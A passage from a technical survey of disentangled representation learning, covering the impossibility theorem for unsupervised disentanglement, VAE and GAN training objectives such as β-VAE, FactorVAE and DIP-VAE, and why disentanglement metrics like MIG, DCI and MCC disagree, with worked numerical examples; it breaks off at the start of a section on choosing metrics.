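The impossibility was arguably already known, and Locatello and colleagues largely conceded this. They introduced the result with "perhaps unsurprisingly" and cited Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) for similar ones. The main ingredient was not entirely new either. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) traces the general idea of maps that scramble the sources without changing their distribution to the 1999 paper, and lists the rotated-Gaussian version among the well-known obstacles to nonlinear ICA.

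Locatello and colleagues claimed novelty for an explicit construction in which every new coordinate depends on every factor. The Darmois construction shows that independent coordinates need not be the true factors, but it doesn't by itself ensure that each coordinate depends on all of them.

The theorem also applies to the models that disentanglement researchers were using. The classical ICA results assume no noise and as many observed variables as sources. The 2019 proof does not require either assumption, because f acts only on the factors. This mattered because the methods of the time sought independent coordinates, which the theorem shows are not enough for disentanglement.

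### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem covers only factorised priors, although Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result to hold for others. Gresele and colleagues argue that the Darmois construction provides one, because it yields independent components even when the sources are correlated. One can convert correlated factors to independent ranks, scramble the ranks as before, and reverse the conversion. The resulting factors have the original correlated distribution. If observations are independent draws, no fixed prior, factorised or not, is enough for identifiability. An additional observed variable, such as a time stamp or a class label, can change this.

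The theorem also assumes continuous factors, but those in dSprites are discrete, which makes the equivalent argument simpler. Every combination of factor values is equally common, so any reshuffling of the combinations among the images leaves the distribution of images unchanged.

A more serious limit is that the theorem concerns arbitrary generative models. It rules out a method that works for every data-generating process, but some methods may still work on some data sets. Locatello and colleagues concluded that success requires inductive biases on both the model and the data, so that the solutions the model favours are the true ones. Linear ICA, for example, recovers the true sources only if the data are a linear mixture of them.

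A second objection is that the theorem is too general to matter, because real images do not come from arbitrary processes and the second program above, which scrambles its factors before drawing, looks contrived. The 2020 commentary accepts the premise, noting that the theorem ignores whatever structure real generative processes have and that some models may naturally converge to the true factors rather than to a scrambled version.

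The objection is fairly convincing for the uniform factors in the worked example. A decoder for the scrambled code would have to reverse two nonlinear conversions and a rotation before rendering the image, so a training method biased toward simple functions might well not learn such a decoder.

This objection is much weaker for a VAE with the usual Gaussian prior, because f can be a plain rotation, with no conversions needed. Let A be the rotation's matrix. If the decoder's first layer multiplies the code by a matrix W, a rival decoder can use WAᵀ instead and produce the same images from the rotated code. The two decoders have the same number of weights and the same sum of squared weights, so a preference for small networks or small weights cannot separate them. Choosing between them requires some other constraint, such as the restriction that the encoder's Gaussians have uncorrelated coordinates.

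The theorem implies that when a model learns a disentangled representation without labels, some assumption must have selected that solution, and the result will carry over only to data that satisfy the assumption. Anyone who reports such a result therefore needs to explain the assumption behind it. The commentary recommends that researchers make the role of inductive biases and supervision explicit. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) still starts from the same premise, that nonlinear ICA has infinitely many solutions without additional structure.

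*Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* shows that suitable structure exists by proving identifiability for conformal maps, which preserve angles. A little supervision can also be enough. In the doctoral thesis *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, Locatello (2021) found that labels for 0.01 to 0.5 per cent of the examples sufficed on seven data sets. The 2019 paper also trained more than 12,000 models to test empirically whether the biases already built into unsupervised methods are good enough.

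## Training without labels: variational and adversarial methods

An unsupervised method can still work despite the impossibility theorem if it favours one solution over the others and that bias suits the data. Most methods build the bias into the VAE's training objective. Some limit how much information the code can carry, and others penalise dependence between its coordinates. A few start instead from image generators that have no encoder.

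### Limiting the information in the code

The β-VAE, which Irina Higgins and others introduced in 2017, multiplies the KL term of the VAE objective by a constant β, usually greater than 1:

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE, and a larger β increases the penalty on the information the encoder records. In the earlier example, recording the heart's horizontal position was worthwhile if it determined at least four pixels. With β = 4 it must determine at least 14, and with β = 60 about 200. The encoder can reduce the penalty by recording the position less precisely, but then the decoder cannot place the heart's edge exactly. The decoder minimizes its expected error by giving intermediate probabilities to the pixels near the edge, which blurs the picture. A factor that affects few pixels may not be worth recording at all.

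The benefit is a more orderly code. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, trained models on pictures of a single soft-edged spot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread the position over four coordinates of the code, and at some points a small change in the code made the spot jump or appear twice. A β-VAE with β = 150 used two coordinates, and the spot moved smoothly.

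Burgess and colleagues suspected that a tight limit on the KL term forces a model to record the most useful factor first. To test this, they gave a decoder the true factors of dSprites, added noise to each, and gradually raised the permitted KL term from 0.5 to 25 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Below 5 nats the model used only the two positions. It began to use size at about 6 nats, and shape and orientation later. The factors were supplied already separated, so the experiment shows the order in which they become useful, but not that a VAE would separate them.

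Burgess and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, now usually called AnnealedVAE, with the objective

E[log p(x|z)] − γ |KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − C|.

The target C starts at zero and rises during training, and a large γ (Burgess and colleagues used 1,000) keeps the KL term close to it. On dSprites, C rose to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps. This looser limit allows sharp reconstructions by the end of training. On a coloured version of dSprites, the model used five separate coordinates for horizontal position, vertical position, size, shape and rotation, used three more for colour, and left two unused. Its reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals by eye. Burgess and colleagues also judged disentanglement by eye, changing one coordinate at a time and looking at the resulting pictures.

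The drawback is that someone must choose the schedule. *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces* (2018) describes a model of scenes with two balls, in which the code captures the larger ball first and the smaller one only once C is high enough. If C stopped rising too early, the smaller ball would be missing from the code. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) argues that a hand-set schedule is hard to control across different data sets, and that finding the best β for an ordinary β-VAE is no easier.

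### The three parts of the KL term

It isn't obvious why a penalty on information should make coordinates independent. The KL term turns out to combine three penalties, only one of which concerns dependence between coordinates. Let q(z) be the average of q(z|x) over all the training images, so that it describes the codes of the data set as a whole, and let q(zⱼ) be the distribution of coordinate j alone. For any code z,

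log [q(z|x) / p(z)] = log [q(z|x) / q(z)] + log [q(z) / ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)] + log [∏ⱼ q(zⱼ) / p(z)],

because q(z) and ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ) cancel. The prior is also a product, ∏ⱼ p(zⱼ), so the last logarithm is a sum over coordinates. Averaging over images and their codes gives the decomposition that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) published in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*:

average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

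The first part is the mutual information between image and code, which measures how much the code reveals about which image produced it. The second is the total correlation, which is zero only if the coordinates are independent. The third measures how far the distribution of each coordinate, taken alone, is from its prior.

For two Gaussian coordinates with correlation ρ, the total correlation is −½ log(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.8 gives −½ log 0.36, or about 0.51 nats.

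Suppose the encoder adds noise of variance 0.1 to each of these coordinates, and the means vary across images as Gaussians with variance 0.9 and covariance 0.8. Each coordinate then has a total variance of 1, as the prior requires, and the correlation between the coordinates is 0.8. The average KL is 2.30 nats, of which 1.79 are mutual information and 0.51 are total correlation, while the third part is zero.

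If the means become uncorrelated while everything else stays the same, the total correlation falls to zero, but the mutual information rises to 2.30 nats, so the average KL does not change. Removing the correlation therefore does not directly lower the β-VAE's loss, whatever the value of β. It lowers the loss only if the extra information improves the reconstruction.

A large KL term also does not guarantee an informative code. The mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of images, which is 13.5 nats for dSprites. A model that reaches the AnnealedVAE target of 25 nats on dSprites must therefore have at least 11.5 nats in the other two parts of the KL term.

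### Penalising total correlation

Chen and colleagues argued that the β-VAE succeeds because it penalizes total correlation. Their method, β-TCVAE, multiplies only the total correlation term by β and leaves the other two terms at their usual weight. In the example above, with β = 4, removing the correlation lowers the penalty from 3.8 to 2.3. Kim and Mnih (2018) independently proposed FactorVAE in *Disentangling by Factorising*. FactorVAE subtracts γ times the total correlation from the ordinary VAE objective, which makes it the same as the β-TCVAE objective when γ = β − 1.

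They differ in how they estimate the total correlation. Computing q(z) exactly would require a pass through the whole data set at every step. Kim and Mnih avoid this with a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones. Each training step works as follows:

1. Encode a batch of images and draw a code for each. These are samples from q(z).
2. Update the encoder and decoder, using the average of log [D(z) / (1 − D(z))] as the estimate of total correlation. Here D(z) is the discriminator's probability that z is a real code.
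3. Encode a second batch, and shuffle each coordinate separately across it, so that a new code might combine the first coordinate of one image with the second coordinate of another. Shuffling preserves the distribution of each coordinate but breaks the dependence between them.
4. Update the discriminator so that it better distinguishes the codes from step 1 from the shuffled ones.

This works because the best possible discriminator outputs q(z) / (q(z) + ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)), which makes D(z) / (1 − D(z)) equal to q(z) / ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ). The average logarithm of that ratio is the total correlation. For example, if the discriminator gives a code a probability of 0.8, the code contributes log 4, or about 1.39. If the coordinates are independent, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every code, and the estimate is zero. In practice the discriminator consistently underestimated the total correlation, but the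 true value still fell during training, and a higher γ lowered it further.

β-TCVAE needs no second network. It estimates q(z) from the current batch, with a correction for the fact that each code lies close to the mean of its own image and usually far from the others. The estimate is biased, but it adds no settings to tune.

Kim and Mnih compared FactorVAE with the β-VAE on dSprites, using ten random seeds per setting and their own disentanglement score. At about the same reconstruction error, FactorVAE's best average score was 0.82 and the β-VAE's was 0.73. Both methods captured horizontal position, vertical position and size but did poorly on orientation and shape. Shape is especially hard because it takes three discrete values, whereas the code's coordinates are continuous.

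In Chen and colleagues' experiments, which used another new score, β-TCVAE generally had the highest median of the methods compared, but about half of its runs could still score poorly. On images of chairs, both β-TCVAE and the β-VAE learned viewing angle, size, leg style and backrest. Only β-TCVAE also learned the chair's material and the rotation of a swivel chair's legs. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its lighter penalty on mutual information, since such subtle properties need more information in the code. But when they removed that penalty, the results did not change significantly.

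Low total correlation does not guarantee disentanglement. Kim and Mnih point out that it is zero when only one coordinate carries information. It is also zero for the scrambled factors in the impossibility theorem, so penalizing total correlation cannot rule them out.

### Penalising covariance

Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, chose a simpler measure of dependence. Their method, DIP-VAE, pushes the covariance matrix of the code towards the identity matrix by subtracting

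λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} Cᵢⱼ² + λ₂ Σᵢ (Cᵢᵢ − 1)²

from the VAE objective. The method has two versions, which differ in the choice of C. DIP-VAE-I uses the covariance of the encoder's means across images. DIP-VAE-II uses the covariance of the sampled codes, which also includes the encoder's noise.

In the earlier example, the off-diagonal entries are 0.8 for both versions, while the diagonal entries are 0.9 for the means and 1 for the sampled codes. The difference matters most for unused coordinates. These have a constant mean and noise of variance 1, which incurs no penalty under DIP-VAE-II. DIP-VAE-I penalises them because their means have variance 0 instead of 1, and this pushes every coordinate into use. With ten coordinates and five varying factors, it can split one factor across several coordinates. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend DIP-VAE-II when the code has more coordinates than the data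 have factors, and expect DIP-VAE-I to suit richer data such as photographs of faces.

A training batch is enough to estimate covariances, but zero covariance does not imply independence. If z₁ is a standard Gaussian, z₂ = (z₁² − 1)/√2 has variance 1 and zero covariance with z₁, even though z₁ determines it completely. Matching higher moments catches some of these cases, and Kumar and colleagues added a penalty on third moments for DIP-VAE-II on dSprites.

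### The cost in reconstruction quality

Kumar and colleagues reported both disentanglement and reconstruction error on dSprites. Their disentanglement score, SAP, is higher when each factor has one coordinate that predicts it much better than any other coordinate does.

| Method | SAP score | Reconstruction error per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.04 | 0.0017 |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 0.08 | 0.0032 |
| β-VAE, β = 60 | 0.55 | 0.0113 |
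| DIP-VAE-I, λ₁ = 10 | 0.19 | 0.0018 |
| DIP-VAE-II, λ₁ = 5 | 0.22 | 0.0023 |
| DIP-VAE-II, λ₁ = 500 | 0.53 | 0.0079 |

The β-VAE had the highest score, but its error was more than six times that of the VAE, and every picture it generated looked like "a hazy blob". Kumar and colleagues argued that DIP-VAE adds no conflict between disentanglement and fitting the data. Its results at modest settings support this, since the score rose with little increase in error. But the DIP-VAE setting that nearly matched the β-VAE's score had more than four times the VAE's error, so DIP-VAE reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it.

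Like the β-VAE, FactorVAE fit the dSprites images less well than a VAE did. Kim and Mnih estimated the average log-likelihood of the images (higher is better) at −43.3 for a VAE, −46.1 for their best-scoring β-VAE and −51.9 for their best-scoring FactorVAE. On a data set of three-dimensional scenes, however, FactorVAE did better than the β-VAE.

Average error can hide the loss of particular factors. Kumar and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict attributes of celebrity photographs from the code. Raising β from 1 to 8 lowered accuracy for wavy hair from 70.2 to 63.7 per cent, but accuracy for a fringe stayed at about 90 per cent. One β-VAE that Kim and Mnih trained on dSprites used only three coordinates, which encoded horizontal position, vertical position and size, and ignored orientation.

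Unused coordinates are therefore harmless only if the model doesn't need them to represent the data. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, call a coordinate collapsed if its average KL divergence from the prior is close to zero. They argue that strong limits on information suit images, because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information, but can discard signal from tabular data, where each column may contain something different. Their objective combines the AnnealedVAE and FactorVAE penalties, so users can relax the limit on information and still penalise dependence between coordinates.

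These first papers do not establish which method is best, partly because they introduced several of the scores along with the methods. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) compared six of the methods in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, and the random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

### Adversarial generators

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator turns random codes into images, and a discriminator learns to distinguish these from real ones. The generator improves by making images that the discriminator classifies as real. There is no encoder and no reconstruction error. The images tend to avoid the blur of a VAE's, but this objective does not train the generator to use its code in an orderly way.

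Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, split the generator's input into a few codes c, which should become meaningful, and noise ε, which supplies the remaining variation. They then rewarded mutual information between c and the generated image x = G(c, ε). Computing this exactly requires p(c|x), which is unknown, so another network, Q, learns to guess the codes from the image. Since the KL divergence between p(c|x) and Q(c|x) cannot be negative,

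I(c; x) ≥ H(c) + E[log Q(c|x)],

where H(c) is the entropy of the codes, a constant if their distribution is fixed. For a code with three equally likely values, H(c) is log 3, or 1.10 nats. If Q can only guess, the bound is zero, and if Q is always certain and right, it is 1.10. Training the generator and Q together to raise the bound therefore favours images from which the codes are easy to recover.

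InfoGAN separated writing style from digit identity on handwritten digits, and pose from lighting on three-dimensional renderings. On celebrity photographs it found codes for hairstyle, glasses and emotion. But when Kim and Mnih ran it on digits, the results varied from seed to seed, and the discriminator eventually classified every image as real. A more stable variant captured only size on dSprites and put some of the position into the code meant for shape. They did not search extensively for a better network design, which may explain some of this failure.

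Maximizing the mutual information between the codes and the image makes the codes easier to infer from the image. It does not ensure that each code controls one factor, because mixing the codes with an invertible function leaves the mutual information unchanged.

Other methods penalise the generator's derivatives, and Galperin and Köthe (2026) mention two in *From Core to Detail*. The Hessian penalty (Peebles et al., 2020) acts on the mixed second derivatives ∂²G/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ, which measure how much the effect of one code depends on the value of another. A pixel with value z₁ + z₂ has a mixed derivative of 0 and incurs no penalty, whereas a pixel with value z₁z₂ has a mixed derivative of 1. Even the true factors of dSprites would not satisfy this penalty exactly, because moving a heart to the right changes the pixels along its edges, and the position of those edges depends on the heart's size.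 OroJaR (2021) instead requires changes in different codes to move the image in perpendicular directions.

### Newer methods: stable features and grouped coordinates

Galperin and Köthe also penalise directions that are not perpendicular, but they do so in a normalizing flow, which is an invertible network that can compute the probability density of the data exactly. Their entropy-ordered flows have as many coordinates as the image has pixel values, so they need no bottleneck during training. After training, users can rank the coordinates by how strongly the images vary along them and keep as many as they like.

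Let Jᵢ be the i-th column of the decoder's Jacobian, which is the direction in which the image moves when coordinate i changes. The training loss is

−log q(x) + λ (Σᵢ log‖Jᵢ‖ − log|det J|),

where q(x) is the model's density for the image. The term in brackets is zero if the columns are perpendicular and positive otherwise. With two coordinates and columns (1, 0) and (0, 2), it is zero. Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives columns of about (0.71, 1.41) and (−0.71, 1.41), and the term rises to 0.22. The rotation therefore changes the loss, although the generated images keep the same distribution. If the two original columns had been equally long, however, they would have stayed perpendicular after any rotation, and the penalty could not have detected it.

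Galperin and Köthe trained the model repeatedly on small photographs of celebrities and counted the coordinates that two runs had in common. Pairs of runs shared about 121 coordinates after 300 passes through the data and 154 after 500. Without the penalty, they shared none. For four kinds of VAE, including FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, two runs of the same kind shared at most 16. Each VAE had only 32 coordinates, so it could not have matched the flow's count, but no more than half of its coordinates reappeared in a second run.

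Agreement between runs is evidence of statistical but not structural identifiability. On dSprites, where the true factors are known, the same penalty strength (λ = 1) gave an average score of 0.14 on the measure Chen and colleagues introduced with β-TCVAE, while β-TCVAE itself scored 0.26. A penalty a tenth as strong matched β-TCVAE's score, but it reduced the number of shared coordinates on the photographs to 25.

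Another approach lets a block of coordinates, rather than a single one, represent a factor. Essalih, Khoufache and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Latent Block Models into Variational Autoencoders for Disentangled Representation Learning*, replace the VAE's standard prior with one that sorts images into clusters and coordinates into blocks. Each combination of cluster and block has its own Gaussian distribution, and the model learns which coordinates belong together. On the three-dimensional scenes that Kim and Mnih used, one block of two coordinates controlled the wall colour, and another block controlled only the object's orientation. A third block still mixed the object's colour and shape with the floor colour.

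Over ten seeds, the average modularity score was 0.90, compared with 0.74 for β-TCVAE and 0.60 for β-VAE. But Essalih and colleagues allowed at most six blocks because the data have six factors, and used four clusters because the objects have four shapes. Someone working with unfamiliar data would not know either number.

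## Measuring disentanglement, and why the metrics disagree

The published scores for FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and DIP-VAE come from different formulas, and one formula can give a code a perfect score while another gives it half that. The formulas disagree partly because some measure modularity (at most one factor per coordinate) and others measure compactness (one coordinate per factor). The rest of the disagreement comes from how they estimate the relation between factors and coordinates. All of the scores require the true factor values, so researchers compute them on data sets such as dSprites.

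### Scores that hold one factor fixed

Irina Higgins and others introduced the BetaVAE score along with the β-VAE. In the version that Locatello and colleagues used, the computation has four steps:

1. Choose a factor at random, and draw 64 pairs of images that share one value of it and vary freely in everything else.
2. Encode the images, take the absolute difference between the two codes in each pair, and average the differences over the pairs.
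3. Repeat this 10,000 times, and train a linear classifier to guess the shared factor from the averaged differences.
4. Report the classifier's accuracy on 5,000 new cases.

If one coordinate holds the size, its difference is zero whenever the images share a size, and the classifier learns to recognise this. The FactorVAE score of Kim and Mnih uses a simpler classifier. It takes a batch of images that share one factor, divides each coordinate's variance in the batch by its variance over the whole data set, and records which coordinate has the lowest ratio. It then matches each coordinate to the factor that was most often shared when that coordinate had the lowest ratio, and the score is the proportion of batches classified correctly. With five factors, guessing gives about 0.2 on either score, rather than zero.

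### Scores based on a factor–coordinate matrix

Four other scores each start from a matrix with one entry for each pair of factor and coordinate, and summarise it in a single number. Let K be the number of factors and m the number of coordinates.

- **Mutual information gap (MIG).** Each entry is the mutual information I between a factor and a coordinate. For each factor, Chen and colleagues subtract the second-highest entry from the highest and divide by the factor's entropy: (I₁ − I₂)/H. MIG is the average over factors.
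- **SAP.** Kumar and colleagues use the same kind of gap, but each entry measures how well a simple model, such as a linear regression, predicts the factor from that coordinate alone.
- **DCI.** Eastwood and Williams train a model to predict each factor from the whole code, and record the importance Rᵢⱼ of coordinate i for factor j. Dividing row i by its sum gives proportions pᵢ, and the coordinate's disentanglement is 1 − H(pᵢ)/log K. The overall score is an average weighted by each coordinate's share of the total importance. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor's column, with log m in place of log K. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.
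- **Modularity.** For each coordinate, Ridgeway and Mozer compare its highest mutual information, I₁, with its mutual information with the other factors: 1 − Σ I²/(I₁²(K − 1)), where the sum runs over those other factors. The score is a plain average over coordinates.

Researchers who prove identifiability theorems mostly use two other measures, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) and R². Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning from 2020 to 2025, and found that 25 used MCC, 9 used R² and 2 used DCI. MCC is the average absolute correlation between factors and coordinates when each factor is paired with a different coordinate, using the pairing that makes this average highest. With Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, transforming a coordinate without changing the order of its values doesn't change the score. R² is the share of the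 factors' variance that a regression on the whole code explains. If the regression is linear, any invertible linear mixture of the factors gets a perfect R².

### One code, several answers

Suppose that factors a and b are independent, codes 1 and 2 are both exact copies of a, and code 3 is a copy of b. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, would split the importance for predicting a about equally between codes 1 and 2.

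No coordinate helps to predict more than one factor, so DCI disentanglement is 1. DCI completeness is 0.68, the average of the two factors' scores. Factor a has proportions (0.5, 0.5, 0), which give 1 − log 2/log 3, or 0.37, and factor b has proportions (0, 0, 1), which give 1. MIG is 0.5, the average of the two factors' gaps. The gap for a is 0 because coordinates 1 and 2 carry the same information about it, and the gap for b is 1.

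| Score | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE, FactorVAE | 1 | The two factors leave different coordinates unchanged |
| DCI disentanglement, Modularity | 1 | No coordinate mixes factors |
| DCI completeness | 0.68 | Factor a occupies two of the three coordinates |
| MIG, SAP | 0.5 | No single coordinate stands out for a |
| MCC | 1 | Each factor has a perfect match, and the spare copy does not count |
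| R² | 1 | The code determines both factors |

Each score is correct under its metric's definition. The code is perfectly modular and loses no information, but it is not compact. Completeness gives partial credit for a factor encoded in two coordinates, whereas a gap-based metric gives none.

Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, tested larger versions of this case. With four factors stored twice each, MIG and SAP were 0, Modularity was 1 and completeness was 0.7. With two factors stored four times each, completeness fell to 0.4, while MIG, already at 0, could not fall further. When they replaced the forest with a lasso, a linear regression that pushes unneeded weights to zero, completeness was 1.0 in both cases because the lasso used only one copy of each factor.

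The scores reverse when a single coordinate encodes both factors. If a and b are each 0 or 1, a coordinate equal to 2a + b determines both. If a second coordinate is unused, MIG and completeness are 1, because only one coordinate carries information about each factor. DCI disentanglement is 0, because that coordinate is equally important for predicting a and b.

### Agreement across trained models

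Such extreme codes may be rare in practice, but the scores also rank trained models differently. Locatello and colleagues computed six scores for thousands of VAEs on seven data sets and compared the resulting rankings. All the scores except Modularity were positively correlated, strongly on dSprites and two of its variants but only mildly on the other four data sets. The BetaVAE score agreed especially well with the FactorVAE score, as did MIG with DCI disentanglement.

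The second pair is surprising, because MIG measures compactness and should resemble SAP more than DCI disentanglement. In their longer 2020 paper, Locatello and colleagues traced this to the matrices by applying every summary formula to every kind of matrix. On the same matrix, MIG, SAP and DCI completeness agreed closely with one another and less closely with DCI disentanglement. SAP's matrix comes from linear classifiers and contains many small entries that the other matrices lack. These entries probably reflect chance correlations and imperfect fitting. So MIG and SAP diverge because they estimate the relations differently, even though they summarise them in the same way.

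Metrics that correlate across many models can still disagree widely about particular ones. Locatello and colleagues show two models whose coordinates look about equally well separated. One has a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.77, and the other has 0.33 and 0.94, so either could be presented as much better, depending on the metric reported.

Modularity's agreement with the other scores changed sharply from one matrix to another, which its formula may explain. Suppose there are five factors, and a coordinate has mutual information of 0.5 with one and 0.25 with each of the other four. Modularity squares these values, which shrinks the smaller ones relative to the largest, so the coordinate scores 1 − (4 × 0.0625)/(0.25 × 4), or 0.75. The DCI formula applied to the same five numbers gives 0.03. Carbonneau and colleagues found Modularity too optimistic in most of their experiments,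 and attributed this to the division by the highest value. They also point out that it does not discount unused coordinates. In a ten-coordinate VAE trained on five factors, half of the average might therefore come from coordinates that contain very little information.

Carbonneau and colleagues trained β-VAEs with 36 different settings on each of two image data sets and ranked the models by each metric. The rankings were often weakly correlated and sometimes negatively correlated, even when the metrics were designed to measure the same property.

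### Counterexamples to individual scores

Definitions cannot account for every disagreement, because some scores fail by their own standard. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, constructed codes by hand to show this. One of them mixes three independent Gaussian factors in every coordinate:

- c₁ = 0.5z₁ + 0.4z₂ + 0.5z₃
- c₂ = 0.4z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 0.5z₃
- c₃ = 0.4z₁ + 0.4z₂ + 0.6z₃

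This entangled code has a FactorVAE score of 1. Fixing z₁ removes about 38 per cent of the variance of c₁ and 24 per cent of the variance of c₂ and c₃, so c₁ has the lowest ratio of remaining to original variance. Likewise, c₂ has the lowest ratio when z₂ is fixed, and c₃ when z₃ is fixed. The score depends only on which coordinate has the lowest ratio, not on how much lower it is. A different entangled code had a BetaVAE score of 0.9967 because each factor still left a recognisable pattern across the coordinates.

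Because SAP uses linear models, it can give a disentangled code a low score and an entangled code a high one. If each coordinate is the fifteenth power of a different factor, the code is an invertible, coordinate-wise change of the factors, but its SAP score is 0.32. If the factors are z₁ and z₂, a code with coordinates z₁, z₂ and z₁²⁵ + z₂²⁵ scores 0.98, although changing either factor changes two coordinates.

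Sepliarskaia and colleagues give two examples against DCI disentanglement, and the second is stronger. In the first, each of 11 coordinates has an importance of 0.8 for its own factor and 0.02 for each of the other ten, and the score is 0.6. They consider this too low, but the importance for other factors adds up to a fifth of each coordinate's total, so a penalty is defensible. In the second, one coordinate captures the first factor perfectly, and another has an importance of only 0.09 for the second factor and 0.01 for the first. The second factor is nearly lost, yet the score is 0.957, because the metric gives little weight to a coordinate with little importance.

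MIG passed both of their tests, but they tested it for compactness, which the coordinate 2a + b also satisfies. MIG also depends on how the coordinates are binned. Carbonneau and colleagues found that MIG fell when they transformed the coordinates of a perfect code nonlinearly or added noise, since either change lowers the estimated mutual information.

### A taxonomy of failures

Joshi and colleagues argue that each metric assumes something about how the factors relate to one another and something about how the code relates to the factors. If either assumption is false, the score can mislead even with unlimited data.

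On the first axis, factors may be independent, or correlated but each still free to vary. One factor may instead be a function of a single other factor, as resistance is of temperature in their circuit example, or of several factors jointly, as voltage is of current and resistance. The second axis consists of nine kinds of encoder, shown here for two factors:

| Encoder | Example of a code | Does it separate the factors? |
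|---|---|---|
| Rescaled | 2a, −b | Yes |
| Bent | a³, tanh b | Yes |
| Linearly mixed | a + b, a − b | No |
| Too few coordinates | 2a | Yes, but b is missing |
| Rescaled copies | 2a, −b, 0.9a, −1.5b | Yes |
| Bent, with extra mixtures | tanh a, b³, ab | Only in the first two coordinates |
| Linearly mixed, with extra coordinates | a + b, a − b, a + 2b | No |
| Spread over several coordinates | sin a, cos a, sin b, cos b | Yes, in pairs |
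| Random | Noise unrelated to a and b | There is nothing to separate |

None of these encoders is trained. Joshi and colleagues drew the factors from a chosen distribution, typically 1,000 samples of five factors, and computed the codes by formula. Any wrong score therefore comes from the metric, not from a badly trained network.

They began with the rescaled code, which should score 1 on every metric. It scored 1 on MCC and R² regardless of how the factors were related. Its DCI disentanglement score fell below 1 when one factor was a function of another, because the predictor could then predict either factor from either coordinate. Their other experiments tested four properties they think a metric should have.

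**Correlation between factors should not change the score.** Take two factors with variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the mixed code (z₁ + εz₂, εz₁ + z₂) with ε between 0 and 1. The correlation between each factor and its matching coordinate is

(1 + ερ)/√(1 + ε² + 2ερ).

With ε = 0.5, this is 0.89 for independent factors and 0.99 for ρ = 0.9, even though the encoder is the same. When two factors are almost perfectly correlated, any mixture of them is almost perfectly correlated with each, so MCC approaches 1. In the experiments, it reached 0.97 for mixed codes. DCI disentanglement erred in the other direction, falling almost to zero for even moderate mixing, which makes a mixed code hard to distinguish from a useless one.

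R² did not change with the correlation, and Joshi and colleagues recommend it for correlated factors. But R² is stable here because a regression can undo the mixing, so a mixed code and a separated one both get a perfect score. R² therefore cannot replace MCC as evidence that individual coordinates match individual factors.

**Losing a factor should lower the score, unless the factor was redundant.** MCC stayed at 1 when the code kept only one factor out of ten, because it averages only over matched pairs. R² fell in proportion to the number of factors kept, to about 0.1 in this case. Joshi and colleagues prove that the DCI disentanglement score tends to 1 as the sample grows, however many factors are missing, because a factor that no coordinate predicts is given no importance and drops out of the weighted average. Their summary of the experiments reports a perfect score with nine of ten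 factors lost, but a more detailed plot in the same paper shows the score declining as factors disappear. The choice of predictor may explain the discrepancy, since a model trained to predict a missing factor can still fit noise and assign importance to some coordinates. Carbonneau and colleagues saw this when a lasso gave pure noise a DCI disentanglement score above 0.3.

Redundant factors are harder for the metrics to handle. A code loses no information by omitting a factor that can be computed from the ones it keeps. When the missing factor is the cube of one that the code keeps, R² and DCI disentanglement correctly stay near 1. But when it depended jointly on two others, as voltage depends on current and resistance, both scores wrongly fell in the experiments. MCC stayed at 1, but it does so even when the missing factor is not redundant.

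**Extra coordinates should not change the score.** The main metrics still distinguished mixed codes from separated ones with twice as many coordinates as factors, but their scores drifted as more coordinates were added. When each factor was spread over several coordinates, MCC fell from about 0.85 at two coordinates per factor to 0.65 at ten, although the factors remained fully recoverable. For linear mixtures, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 at 1.5 coordinates per factor to 0.80 at ten, although the factors were just as thoroughly mixed. Only the rescaled copies kept stable scores on every metric.

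**A random code should score zero.** With n samples, the correlation between a factor and an unrelated coordinate varies around zero by about 1/√n. MCC uses the best matches among m coordinates, and the largest of m such chance correlations is about √(2 log(m)/n). Joshi and colleagues report that pure noise gets an MCC of 0.83 when there are half as many coordinates as samples. DCI disentanglement was moderately inflated, and R², which they measured on held-out samples, stayed near zero.

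They conclude that MCC is unreliable whenever m/n exceeds about 0.1. This threshold is too simple, because the formula depends on log m, not m. For their 0.83 case, the formula gives 0.48, which corresponds to ten coordinates and only twenty samples. With 4,096 coordinates and 8,192 samples, the ratio is also one half, but chance correlations would reach only about 0.05. With the same number of coordinates and 400 samples, they would reach about 0.2, which is still enough to distort a comparison. Scoring a random code of the same size is safer than relying on the ratio.

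Joshi and colleagues did not test discrete factors, encoders with random outputs or trained networks, so their study shows that these errors can occur, but not how often. Two of the conditions are common, however. Real factors are often correlated, and sparse autoencoders usually have far more coordinates than there are labelled factors.

### Choosing and reporting metrics

The choice should follow from the claim that the score is supposed to support:

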